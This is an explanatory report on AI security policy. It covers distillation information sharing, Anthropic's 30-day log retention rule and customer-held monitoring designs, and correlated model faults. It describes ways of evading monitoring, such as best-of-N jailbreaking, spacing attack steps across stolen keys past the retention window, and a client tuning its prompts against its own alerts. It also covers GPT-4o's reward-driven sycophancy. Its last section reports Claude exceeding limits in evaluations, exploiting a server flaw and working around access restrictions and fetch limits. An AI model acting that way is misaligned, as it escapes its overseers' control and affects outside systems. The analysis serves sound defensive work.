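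The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often confuse. In a distillation campaign, if Anthropic tells OpenAI about a suspicious prompt pattern, that is information sharing, which is voluntary and continuous, and flows in several directions. If a law requires Anthropic to notify a government body after the attack, that is incident reporting. Banning the attackers' accounts and fixing the weakness they exploited is incident response.

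The Forum argues that sharing information should not automatically trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would then share less. This concern is reasonable, since early warnings are often uncertain. But the Forum represents the companies that would have to report, and if they alone decide what to disclose outside the group, clients and governments may never hear of a serious problem.

### Sharing an indicator without sharing a client's records

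Companies can warn each other without exchanging customer records. If a provider finds 2,000 fake accounts, all registered through the same obscure email domain, it can tell its rivals the domain without revealing who its legitimate clients are. Each rival can then search its own records for matches and keep the results private.

Pooling the records themselves would let investigators find links that no company had noticed, such as a payment card used once at each of four providers. But it would also expose prompts, client names and patterns of use to direct competitors. Nothing in the Forum's public descriptions suggests that its members pool customer records in this way.

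An indicator can still point to the wrong person or reveal too much. Alibaba's accounts used residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections, so an address on a shared blocklist might belong to an innocent household. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their customers' requests, so a sample prompt from that traffic might give a rival a customer's password. Alibaba inserted a fixed instruction into each request to make Claude write out its reasoning, and a provider could share that instruction without the rest of the conversation.

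### Competition law, trade secrets and liability

Competition law is relevant because the companies sharing information are rivals of each other and of the companies they want to exclude. In 2014, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing cybersecurity information was unlikely to break antitrust law. FDD, a Washington think tank that focuses on national security, explains in *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) that the agencies made an exception for information that could reveal important business details or affect prices. FDD argues that this has made AI companies cautious.

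The Internet Governance Project's *defending cyberspace* (2026) calls such legal barriers "a myth", because technical threat data is quite different from information on prices or output. It instead blames government-run clearinghouses that don't provide useful information in time.

That argument is persuasive for an email domain or a malicious prompt, but less so for some evidence of distillation. The security agencies advise providers to compare what customers pay for with how much they use. If rivals exchanged those figures, they would learn about each other's pricing and largest customers. An agreement to refuse service to the same company could also look like an illegal boycott. It is safer for each provider to receive the indicators and then decide for itself what to do about the accounts.

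Sharing information can also expose trade secrets. A company that explains how it recognised a distiller also reveals how its detector works, and a leak would help the next distiller avoid the detector. If the company warns rivals about a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, it also reveals how far its research has advanced.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces some of these risks by protecting companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators of a cyber threat with each other or the federal government. They must first remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. The Act does not permit boycotts or exchanges of prices or customer lists, so it protects companies that share indicators far more than companies that pool client records.

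Whether it covers distillation is less certain. Its definition of a threat excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service. Using stolen cards or API keys goes well beyond that, but a distiller who pays for genuine accounts and breaks only the terms would be a harder case. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence. He thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but he told Roll Call for *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that Congress should update them to include distillation attacks.

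Congress has extended the Act for short periods since its original term ended in September 2025, and the latest extension expires on 11 December 2026. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, has refused to allow a long renewal without an amendment restricting government pressure on social media companies. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November that banks, utilities and other industries wanted Congress to extend the protections to 2035.

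The uncertainty has not obviously stopped existing sharing. Daniel had not seen "too much change", but thought it might have discouraged organisations from starting or expanding their participation. These could include AI companies that are only beginning to build sharing arrangements.

### Plans for a government-backed centre

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government proposed an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC) to circulate threat intelligence among AI companies, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Banks and hospitals already have similar centres. In February 2026, an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that a draft plan was under review but there was no launch date, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

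By September, the government had set up a different service called Gold Eagle. According to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), Gold Eagle collects and checks reports of software flaws found with AI so that vendors can fix them. It is not designed to trace fake accounts across AI providers, and companies still report active attacks through other channels.

In its April memo, the White House promised to share intelligence about distillation with American AI companies. In October, *bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) described a proposal for NIST to write guidance on the problem. Neither measure would by itself create a permanent place for companies to compare evidence. CISA, the agency best known for this work, may also have less influence than before. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026)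 reported that CISA was absent from the new task force, and that experts warned this could hamper the group's work with infrastructure operators.

### What the sharing has achieved

The Forum says its first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but it has not published a case in which a warning from one member stopped a named campaign at another. Anthropic's statement that partners helped confirm some attributions is better evidence because it describes a specific use. However, Anthropic does not say which campaigns the partners helped with or whether it would have identified those campaigns without them.

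Alibaba's campaign, the largest Anthropic has measured, ran from May to July 2026, after the reported cooperation against distillation had begun. Data sharing did not prevent the campaign. It might have helped Anthropic find the campaign sooner, but there is no public account of when the first warning arrived or how many exchanges Anthropic blocked.

The companies could publish more without naming their clients. For each shared indicator, they could report how many accounts it matched, how many of those turned out to be legitimate, and whether the recipient was already investigating them. If few of the matches were new to the recipient, that would suggest the companies were mostly telling each other what they already knew.

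### Safety and commercial interest

AI companies would want to stop distillation even if it posed no danger to the public. A rival that copies a model's abilities avoids much of the cost of developing them and can sell a competing product for less. Anthropic also argues that distillation is unsafe because a model's safeguards do not transfer when another company distils it. Anthropic's research found that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological or cybersecurity abilities even when the training examples contain little about those subjects.

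The commercial motive is a reason to look for independent evidence of how large that danger is, though it does not make the danger less real. The safety benefit of blocking the accused companies depends on what they could do without Claude. If they would reach the same abilities three months later, blocking them delays them by three months, which might be valuable if governments and security teams used the time well. Anthropic's counts do not show how long the delay would be.

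A provider loses money to distillers, so it has a strong reason to warn other companies about them. It has less reason to tell competitors about a fault in its own model that harmed clients. Cooperation on distillation is therefore weak evidence that companies would tell each other about embarrassing failures, although the Forum's exchange of jailbreaks suggests that they do share some weaknesses.

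Work against distillation can also protect other people. Proxy networks use API keys stolen from legitimate businesses, so finding those networks can help a client discover that its keys were stolen. Most of the accounts behind the fraudulent dating apps in Anthropic's September report also belonged to Chinese proxy networks, and Anthropic says its general detection of account abuse often disrupts such accounts.

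However, some countermeasures could harm innocent clients. The security agencies recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers so that the copied material is less useful. If a provider mistook an insurer's repetitive claims-sorting for distillation and altered the answers, the insurer might make bad decisions for months before anyone noticed, whereas a blocked client would know that something was wrong and could complain.

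## The dispute over 30-day data retention for business customers

Anthropic's investigators needed stored records to trace the espionage and distillation campaigns, but they had few from clients with zero data retention. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that it could not safely offer its most capable models with zero data retention, and it required 30 days of storage for all users of those models. Many businesses found this hard to accept. By September, Anthropic and OpenAI had each proposed to run automated monitoring on records that the client keeps. These designs would address most of the clients' complaints, but neither company has explained how its design would catch an attacker who works through several clients at once.

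### The rule of 9 June

Anthropic introduced the 30-day retention rule with two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. Fable is on general sale, while Anthropic offers Mythos only to approved partners. According to *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, prompts and outputs are stored for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. *Covered Models*, Anthropic's list of models under the rule, now includes four newer versions, the latest two from 9 November.

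Most customers noticed no difference, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, whether they bought Claude from Anthropic or through AWS, Google or Microsoft. They could keep their existing terms for older models, but to use the new ones they had to turn storage on, either for a single workspace or, on Microsoft's Azure, by setting up a separate subscription. The research firm Forrester warned in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) that the rule overrode agreements clients had already negotiated, with no way to opt out.

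Anthropic said it would use the records only for safety, would not train new models on them and would delete them after 30 days in almost all cases. Its June policy let employees open a conversation only if its systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the client had asked in writing. The reviewers' tools also prevented copying. The version in force in December, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is looser. It mentions flagged content only as an example of when human review can happen, no longer requires the potential harm to be serious, and omits the line about copying. In both versions, Anthropic promises to record every access in a log that reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic's practice may not have changed with its wording, but clients have to rely mostly on the wording to judge that practice.

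Forrester also noted that the 30-day period lined up with a White House order on sharing new models with the government before release, and raised the possibility of government access to the records. The connection is weak because the order, as Forrester describes it, covers models and not customers' prompts.

### Why clients objected

Two days after the rule took effect, TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) reported that Microsoft had limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the policy. This narrow restriction applied to the model menu in Microsoft's internal versions of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft tells employees to avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Staff could still choose other Claude models, which came with zero data retention.

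Microsoft was meanwhile offering Fable 5 to its customers through Foundry. The two decisions do not necessarily conflict, because Microsoft's lawyers had to decide whether to let Microsoft's source code and plans be stored, and customers could make that choice for their own data.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which draws on talks with more than 100 organisations, reports other clients' objections. A business that takes on another company to store data has to notify all its own customers and update its contracts, which is a lot of work. Many clients also hold material that only certain people may read, such as privileged legal documents, drug-safety reports and financial information that is not yet public. They accepted that a person should look at serious alerts, but wanted it to be one of their own trained and authorised staff.

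A bank advising on a secret merger, for example, keeps a list of everyone who knows about the deal. If a safety system flags a conversation about the merger and an Anthropic reviewer opens it, someone the bank has never vetted learns information that could move share prices. Even if the reviewer handles it properly, the bank still has to explain the disclosure to its regulator and its client.

Stored requests can also be stolen. A company that sends 50,000 requests a day would have 1.5 million in storage at any time under the 30-day rule, compared with almost none under zero data retention. A provider that holds logs for thousands of companies is a more attractive target than any one of those companies, and a single break-in could expose all of their logs.

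These complaints come mainly from large firms. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic's 100 organisations were a self-selected group of big buyers, not a survey of the market. The group included every US bank that regulators class as globally important. A small company with a zero-retention agreement may have had the same worries but much less influence.

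### Two designs that leave the records with the client

In a mid-August risk report, Anthropic predicted that customers would dislike its 30-day retention policy and saw a real danger of losing them, especially if competitors did not adopt similar policies. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes the report as calling retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

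A week later, on 19 August, OpenAI chose not to follow and instead previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related interactions while the content stays on infrastructure the client controls. OpenAI was also developing an option in which it would store the content, encrypted with keys that only the client holds. When the system detects a risk, the client receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the account. The client can investigate using its own records and choose what to show OpenAI if it appeals.

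According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, Bloomberg named Microsoft among the early testers, and the *Wall Street Journal* interpreted the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers. The timing supports that reading, but the design could still be good even if OpenAI is using it to attract customers.

Anthropic responded the next day. The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data* reports that Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, described a similar system that the company had been developing with its customers. On 1 September, Anthropic announced it as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Anthropic supplies automated monitoring that analyses a rolling window of the client's traffic, and alerts go to the client's staff. The client can choose separately whether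 to keep the stored records in its own cloud account, use its own encryption keys, and have the review fully automated. Anthropic doesn't charge for these options, but the client's cloud company bills the client for storing and moving the data.

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described this as Anthropic backing away after pushback. That is true for clients that qualify, but 30-day storage remains the default for all others using these models, including organisations with zero data retention that have not received notice that they are eligible.

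Anthropic also offered eligible clients ordinary zero data retention on the new models until EFS was ready. The arrangement covers their internal business applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it if a client misuses it. Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all the traffic.

### What the companies have deployed since

Anthropic released Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) in late November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. A day later, *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (Europa Press, 2026) reported that the first customers had EFS.

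EFS is a public beta, open to eligible organisations. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that when the monitoring finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a file called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The client's security team can collect the file from its own storage or feed it into its existing alert-management software. EFS works on Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with support for Microsoft Foundry still to come. Anthropic has not said how many clients use it or what it has detected.

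Less is known publicly about OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing. The main sources are a blog post and a press briefing. OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. No sign of either had appeared by early December, although the company may have given the paper to customers privately.

### The argument for retention

Anthropic's case for the June rule depends on three claims:

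1. Some attacks become visible only across many requests.
2. Detecting those attacks requires stored records.
3. The provider must store the records.

The evidence for the first claim is good, although one of Anthropic's examples is weaker than the others. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99.5% of such variations, and each one succeeds or fails independently. An attacker who sends 300 has a 78% chance that at least one will work:

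1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

But the safeguard will also have blocked about 298 requests, and each block was visible on its own. A simple count of blocked requests per account would expose this attacker.

Attacks made up of requests that each look innocent are better evidence. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access and what security tools can detect in a later one. A security researcher might ask either question. The espionage group that Anthropic caught in 2025 divided its work in much the same way. OpenAI also accepts the first claim, although it was competing for customers who would have preferred to hear that screening each request was enough. Neither company has published the share of attacks that such screening misses.

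The second claim is true if "records" can mean something less than full conversations. Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research observes in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it stores something. What it has to store depends on the attack. A counter is enough to detect best-of-N jailbreaking, but connecting Houze's two conversations would require at least a short description of each.

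Investigators need the full text when they do not know in advance what to look for. If they discover a new method of attack in October, they can search the stored text for earlier uses of it. A counter designed in August would have recorded only what its designers thought to count at the time. Anthropic also wanted the records to help it reduce false alarms, which usually requires a person or an automated system to reread the text that set off the alarm.

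None of this shows that 30 days is the right period. Anthropic says it needs to store data for "a meaningful period of time", and Help Net Security notes that the company does not argue for 30 days in particular. Anthropic's own cases give a rough check. Detecting and mapping the espionage campaign took about 24 days at most, so a 30-day log would only just have covered the whole investigation. But the activist in the 2026 case used stolen keys for a month, and by the end of it the earliest requests would have been about to be deleted unless Anthropic's systems had already flagged them.

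Both new designs contradict the third claim, because the provider's software can examine records kept in the client's storage. Anthropic's September announcement repeats the first two claims almost unchanged, saying that effective detection requires data that software can correlate "across time and accounts", but it no longer says that Anthropic must hold the data. Even under the June rule, Anthropic did not hold all the records, because those of clients on Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform stayed with Amazon and Google.

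Anthropic also set aside the second claim for some clients. From September until EFS arrived almost twelve weeks later, it offered them its most capable models without requiring anyone to store the records it had called essential. It presumably judged that large, identifiable companies using the models internally were a tolerable risk. That is reasonable, but it means Anthropic considered retention essential for customers in general but not for every customer.

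The third claim is harder to dismiss when an attack spans several clients. Software running inside one bank's account can find patterns in that bank's logs, but detecting a pattern that five companies share requires a system that receives information from all five.

### The three arrangements compared

| Step | 30-day retention (June) | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
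|---|---|---|---|
| Where the logs sit | With Anthropic, or with the cloud company | With the client; OpenAI was developing an option to host them | In the client's own cloud account, if it chooses |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud company, unless an eligible client adds its own | The client | The client, if it chooses |
| What software reads the logs | Automated safety systems | OpenAI's automated systems | Automated monitoring, which AWS or Google operates on the services they run |
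| What the provider learns | Which content its systems flagged, and what it says if a reviewer opens it | The category and severity of an alert | No content reaches its staff; whether Anthropic receives a copy of the alert is undisclosed |
| Who reviews a flag | A small group of approved reviewers | The client | The client |
| Who can act | Anthropic, the cloud company or the client | OpenAI or the client | The client; what Anthropic can do about a Safety Case is undisclosed |

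The two newer systems differ most in what the provider learns. OpenAI says it receives a signal and may act on it. Anthropic says alerts go directly to clients, whose staff "take it from there". Anthropic may also record that an alert occurred, as it does with ordinary classifier results under zero data retention, but it does not say so in its announcement.

### One attacker and five clients

Suppose an attacker has stolen API keys from a bank, a hospital, a law firm, a retailer and a software company, and wants to break into a water utility. The attacker uses the bank's key to ask about known flaws in the utility's remote-access software, the hospital's key to request a program that tests for one of those flaws, and the law firm's key to ask which security products would detect the program. They use the retailer's key to request a friendly email inviting an engineer to log in, and the software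 company's key to sort the stolen files. The attacker's own software adds the same odd project name to every request.

Under 30-day retention, Anthropic has the records of all five clients if they all buy directly from it. A program that searches for rare shared phrases could find the project name. Reviewers could then open any flagged conversations, recognise the plan, block the five keys and warn the utility. Anthropic has not said how routinely it compares traffic across business clients, but its threat reports show that its investigators can link accounts once they have a lead.

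An attacker who knows the rule can work around it by spacing the five steps 12 days apart. The whole operation then takes 48 days, and no 30-day window contains more than three steps. The attacker would also benefit if the clients used different clouds. If the bank and the hospital were on Bedrock, AWS would have two of the five sets of records and Anthropic three, so neither company could see the whole plan unless one of them shared what it had found.

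With Private Safety Processing, the five sets of records are stored in five places. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the threats it wants to detect, but one company can have many accounts, and OpenAI does not say whether the system compares accounts from different companies. If the system examines each client separately, it will find only one ordinary-looking step in each and may not raise an alert.

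Even five alerts might not help, because OpenAI would have to distinguish them from alerts triggered by harmless activity at all its other clients. The project name would connect the five cases, but a signal that contains only a category and a severity doesn't include that name.

EFS has the same gap. Anthropic says it monitors across sessions and accounts and looks for signs of stolen credentials, so it might catch the thief at the retailer, because the retailer's key had never before been used to write to water engineers. The retailer would receive a Safety Case, cancel the key and perhaps regard the matter as closed. Anthropic has not said publicly that its system would then check the other four clients. On Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment, so Anthropic could not run that check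 alone.

The published descriptions therefore support the claim that the systems can detect risks within one client. Whether either system can link activity across several clients is undisclosed, and so is the length of Anthropic's rolling window. Help Net Security points out that this length is needed to work out what an attacker could hide by waiting.

The provider may still be able to link some attacks without reading any content. If the thief sends requests straight to the provider with all five keys, the same internet address may appear each time, and the provider's servers receive that address wherever the prompts are stored. This fails if the attacker varies the address or uses the clients' own chatbots, because those requests arrive from the clients' servers. Neither company says in its announcement whether it compares such details across clients.

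Two additions could close much of the gap. The simpler one is to search for a reported pattern wherever each client's data is stored. If the retailer told Anthropic about the odd project name, Anthropic could add it to the monitoring software, which would search the other clients' stored traffic and alert each one separately. No client would see another's records. This depends on one client noticing and reporting the attack, and on the cloud companies installing the new pattern quickly.

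The other addition could work without a first report. Each client's monitor would convert rare phrases into short codes, known as hashes, and send only the codes to a shared matching service. Identical codes from five clients would reveal a link without the text leaving any of them. However, whoever runs the service could guess a phrase, compute its code and see who had sent it. They could use the code for "Project Falcon", for example, to find out which bank was working on a merger of that name. Adding enough noise to hide each client's participation, as client-level differential privacy does, would probably also hide a match among five clients.

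### A client that receives its own alerts

The customer-held designs work well when the client is the victim. A bank wants to know if someone has stolen its key or if an employee is using Claude to break into other companies, and its security team has good reason to act. Wells Fargo's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, said of the arrangement, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

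Under EFS, a company that is itself the abuser receives the alerts about its own abuse. One example is the Chinese app studio whose dating apps used Claude to pose as human. A studio like that would receive a Safety Case reporting suspicious activity on its account. It could then change its instructions, wait to see whether another Safety Case arrived, and repeat this until the alerts stopped, in effect using the monitoring to avoid detection. OpenAI's clients could experiment in the same way, but OpenAI would also receive the signal and could close the account before they succeeded.

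A dishonest client also controls the evidence. According to The Stack, clients can store the records under their own retention policies. A client might set a very short retention period, or change the permissions so that the monitoring software could not read everything. Anthropic could reasonably refuse to serve any client whose logs its software cannot read, but it has not said whether it does. With OpenAI's system, a client that appeals chooses which records to share, and OpenAI cannot check what is missing without an independent record of what the client sent.

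Anthropic's main protection against this problem is probably its choice of clients. EFS is for eligible organisations, and an established bank has more to lose than a newly registered app studio. Under the interim arrangement, real-time classifiers still score each request, and outsiders can still report abuse. These checks should catch crude misuse, but they are weakest against patterns that emerge over many requests, which were Anthropic's reason for requiring storage.

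Eligibility is also less reassuring when a client resells access. Some products built on Claude may extend zero data retention to their own business customers, under terms agreed with Anthropic. The life scientists whom Anthropic cut off in 2026 kept reaching Claude through partner services that had zero data retention. Cognition, which sells AI programming agents, welcomed EFS partly because its customers' data and identities "never leave our side". Cognition would then have to find an attacker who had two accounts with it, since Anthropic would not know who held either account.

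### Who works through the alerts

A client that takes over review must also deal with the false alarms. At the rates in the earlier classifier example, a law firm with 2,000 conversations a month would receive about two false alarms a month and a real one about once every four years, so its staff would dismiss nearly a hundred false alarms for each real one. EFS looks for patterns instead of judging single conversations, so its rates may be quite different, but Anthropic has not published them.

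A reviewer at the provider sees alerts from many clients and soon learns what a real attack looks like, but the law firm's reviewer knows whether a strange request was part of a real case. The best arrangement would combine their knowledge by having clients tell the provider which alerts were genuine, so that it could improve the detectors. Neither company says whether clients must do this.

Clients also have to trust the software that reads their records. Gogia considers OpenAI's approach entirely feasible, but thinks verification is the difficult part. Tetali's 2026 conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, proposes encryption and secure hardware that lets outsiders confirm which program is running. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, lists appeals, security incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. The provider must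 keep updating the monitor because attackers change their methods. A client that has verified that one version sends out only a category and a severity would have to check each new version or accept the provider's word for it.

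## Model faults that reached many customers at once

A model can fail without being attacked. If an insurer and a hospital use the same AI provider, one bad update can give both of them wrong answers on the same morning, even if they have nothing else in common. Engineers call it correlated failure when several systems fail together because they depend on the same thing.

Suppose 100 insurers each run their own claims software, and each has a 1% chance of a serious fault in any month. If the faults are independent, on average one insurer has a fault each month, and the chance that ten or more have one in the same month is about one in 13 million. Now suppose all 100 rely on one provider's model, with the same 1% monthly chance of a serious fault. Each insurer's risk is unchanged, but all 100 fail together about once every eight years. Policyholders cannot avoid the fault by switching between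 these insurers, and an insurer that uses a second copy of the model to check the first may get the same mistake twice.

Pooling should work well for faults that reach many customers at once, because a pooled total is most sensitive to events that affect every client. The provider can also usually fix the fault without its clients' help. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic have both missed such faults despite having far more data than any client.

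### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT chatbot, sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses the term for a model that pursues human approval, for example by tailoring its answers to look better without improving them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, particularly for people's mental health.

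The company had checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat and personality, using fixed sets of test prompts | Generally good results |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide | No specific result for this update |
| A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use | The small group who tried the update seemed to like it |
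| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |

None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the company had not added that work to its release process. The expert testers did not identify sycophancy either, though some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI based its decision on the favourable numbers despite the testers' unease.

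The fault arose partly from how OpenAI used feedback in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week, attributed the fault to too much focus on short-term feedback.

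The A/B test also included thumbs ratings, so OpenAI judged the model partly by a measure it had trained the model to score well on. More data would not have exposed the mistake, because pooling reduces random error but does not correct a measure that favours the wrong behaviour. Suppose users give each version 10,000 ratings and approve of 80% of the old version's answers and 82% of the new one's. That gap is 3.6 times the size that chance would typically produce. With 100,000 ratings each, the same gap would be 11 times the typical chance difference, and OpenAI would be even more confident in the flattering version. OpenAI needed a test of whether the model would disagree with users who were wrong.

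OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Staff monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

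OpenAI responded quickly, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so a fault lasting a few days could still affect a great many people. OpenAI does not explain why feedback was favourable before the release but revealed the problem afterwards. One possible reason is that a full release brings in written complaints and striking examples, which give more information than a rating, and the company did thank the people who had spoken up.

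Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks, planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, and said it would sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

OpenAI also promised to announce small updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. A client company whose chatbot starts behaving oddly can investigate much faster if it knows that the model changed that day. However, both of OpenAI's accounts are about ChatGPT and do not discuss software that clients had built on GPT-4o.

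### Three bugs in the systems that run Claude

In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traced the decline to three overlapping bugs in the infrastructure that runs the model.

| Bug | When it affected users | Models and share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | From 5 August; Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September | Sonnet 4: 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
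| Misconfigured servers produced stray characters | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4; no share given |
| A compiler error corrupted the choice of words | From 25 or 26 August; Anthropic reversed the change on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4; no share given |

The first bug sent ordinary requests to servers set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could handle much longer documents. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the bug much worse, and it peaked two days later. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too, so some people had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

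A client's exposure also depended on where it bought Claude. On Amazon Bedrock, the routing bug affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's platform less than 0.0004%. The other two bugs did not reach either platform. Failures are therefore correlated partly because clients share a model and partly because they share servers and the software that runs on them. A client that bought Claude from two providers could have compared them, but at these rates it would have needed a lot of traffic to see a difference.

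The compiler error was the hardest to diagnose. Claude writes one token at a time by calculating the probability of each possible next token and choosing among the more likely ones. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. An error in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for a chip, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results on Google's TPU chips. A workaround that Anthropic had added in December 2024 for a related problem hid the error. In August, engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. The error then appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

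Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the results were too noisy. Suppose Claude normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, but only 60% on the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the average score falls by 0.16 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. Anthropic would need about 250,000 questions for the drop to be twice the typical chance variation. And if the test questions went straight to correctly configured servers, the test could not detect a routing bug at any size. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

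User complaints were the other source of evidence, but at first they looked like the usual variation in feedback. By late August they were frequent and persistent enough for Anthropic to open an investigation. Negative reports jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's change to the traffic. Anthropic says it "lacked a clear way" to match complaints to its recent changes. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause.

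Better labels on existing telemetry might have helped. Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests a day, and users give a thumbs-down to 1% of answers from the right servers and 2% of answers from the wrong ones. If 800 requests a day are misrouted, the daily total rises from 1,000 thumbs-downs to 1,008, which nobody would notice. But if each rating is labelled with the server type, an engineer can look at those 800 requests separately. Over a week, they would receive about 112 thumbs-downs instead of the expected 56, a difference far too large to be chance. The engineer could find this without reading any conversations, but only by thinking to compare the servers.

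Anthropic's privacy and security controls made the cause harder to find. They limit how and when engineers can open users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers could not examine many of the faulty answers they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs. Anthropic does not estimate how many days this added. Even with full access, an engineer could still have rerun a failed prompt and got a good answer. Zero data retention would make finding the cause harder still, because there would be no stored conversations to open.

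Anthropic said it would build tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy, and asked users to keep reporting bad answers. Client organisations could also contribute evidence without exposing their work. Suppose 100 clients each send Claude the same 200 invented test questions every day and give Anthropic only their scores. In two weeks they would collect 280,000 answers. With that many, the 0.16-point drop in the example above would be about twice the usual chance variation, and it would be detectable ten days before the routing bug got worse. Chance alone would produce a drop that large about once every two years. The questions would have to resemble real work, though, and they would miss a fault that affected only unusually long documents or rare languages.

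### A false police tip and other unintended actions

Anthropic has also reported faults in Claude's own behaviour. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes actions that Claude took on real websites and servers during evaluations or Anthropic's internal use, not at client organisations. These cases are still useful evidence about monitoring, because client confidentiality cannot explain why Anthropic was slow to find problems in its own tests.

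In these cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. It also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal and attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

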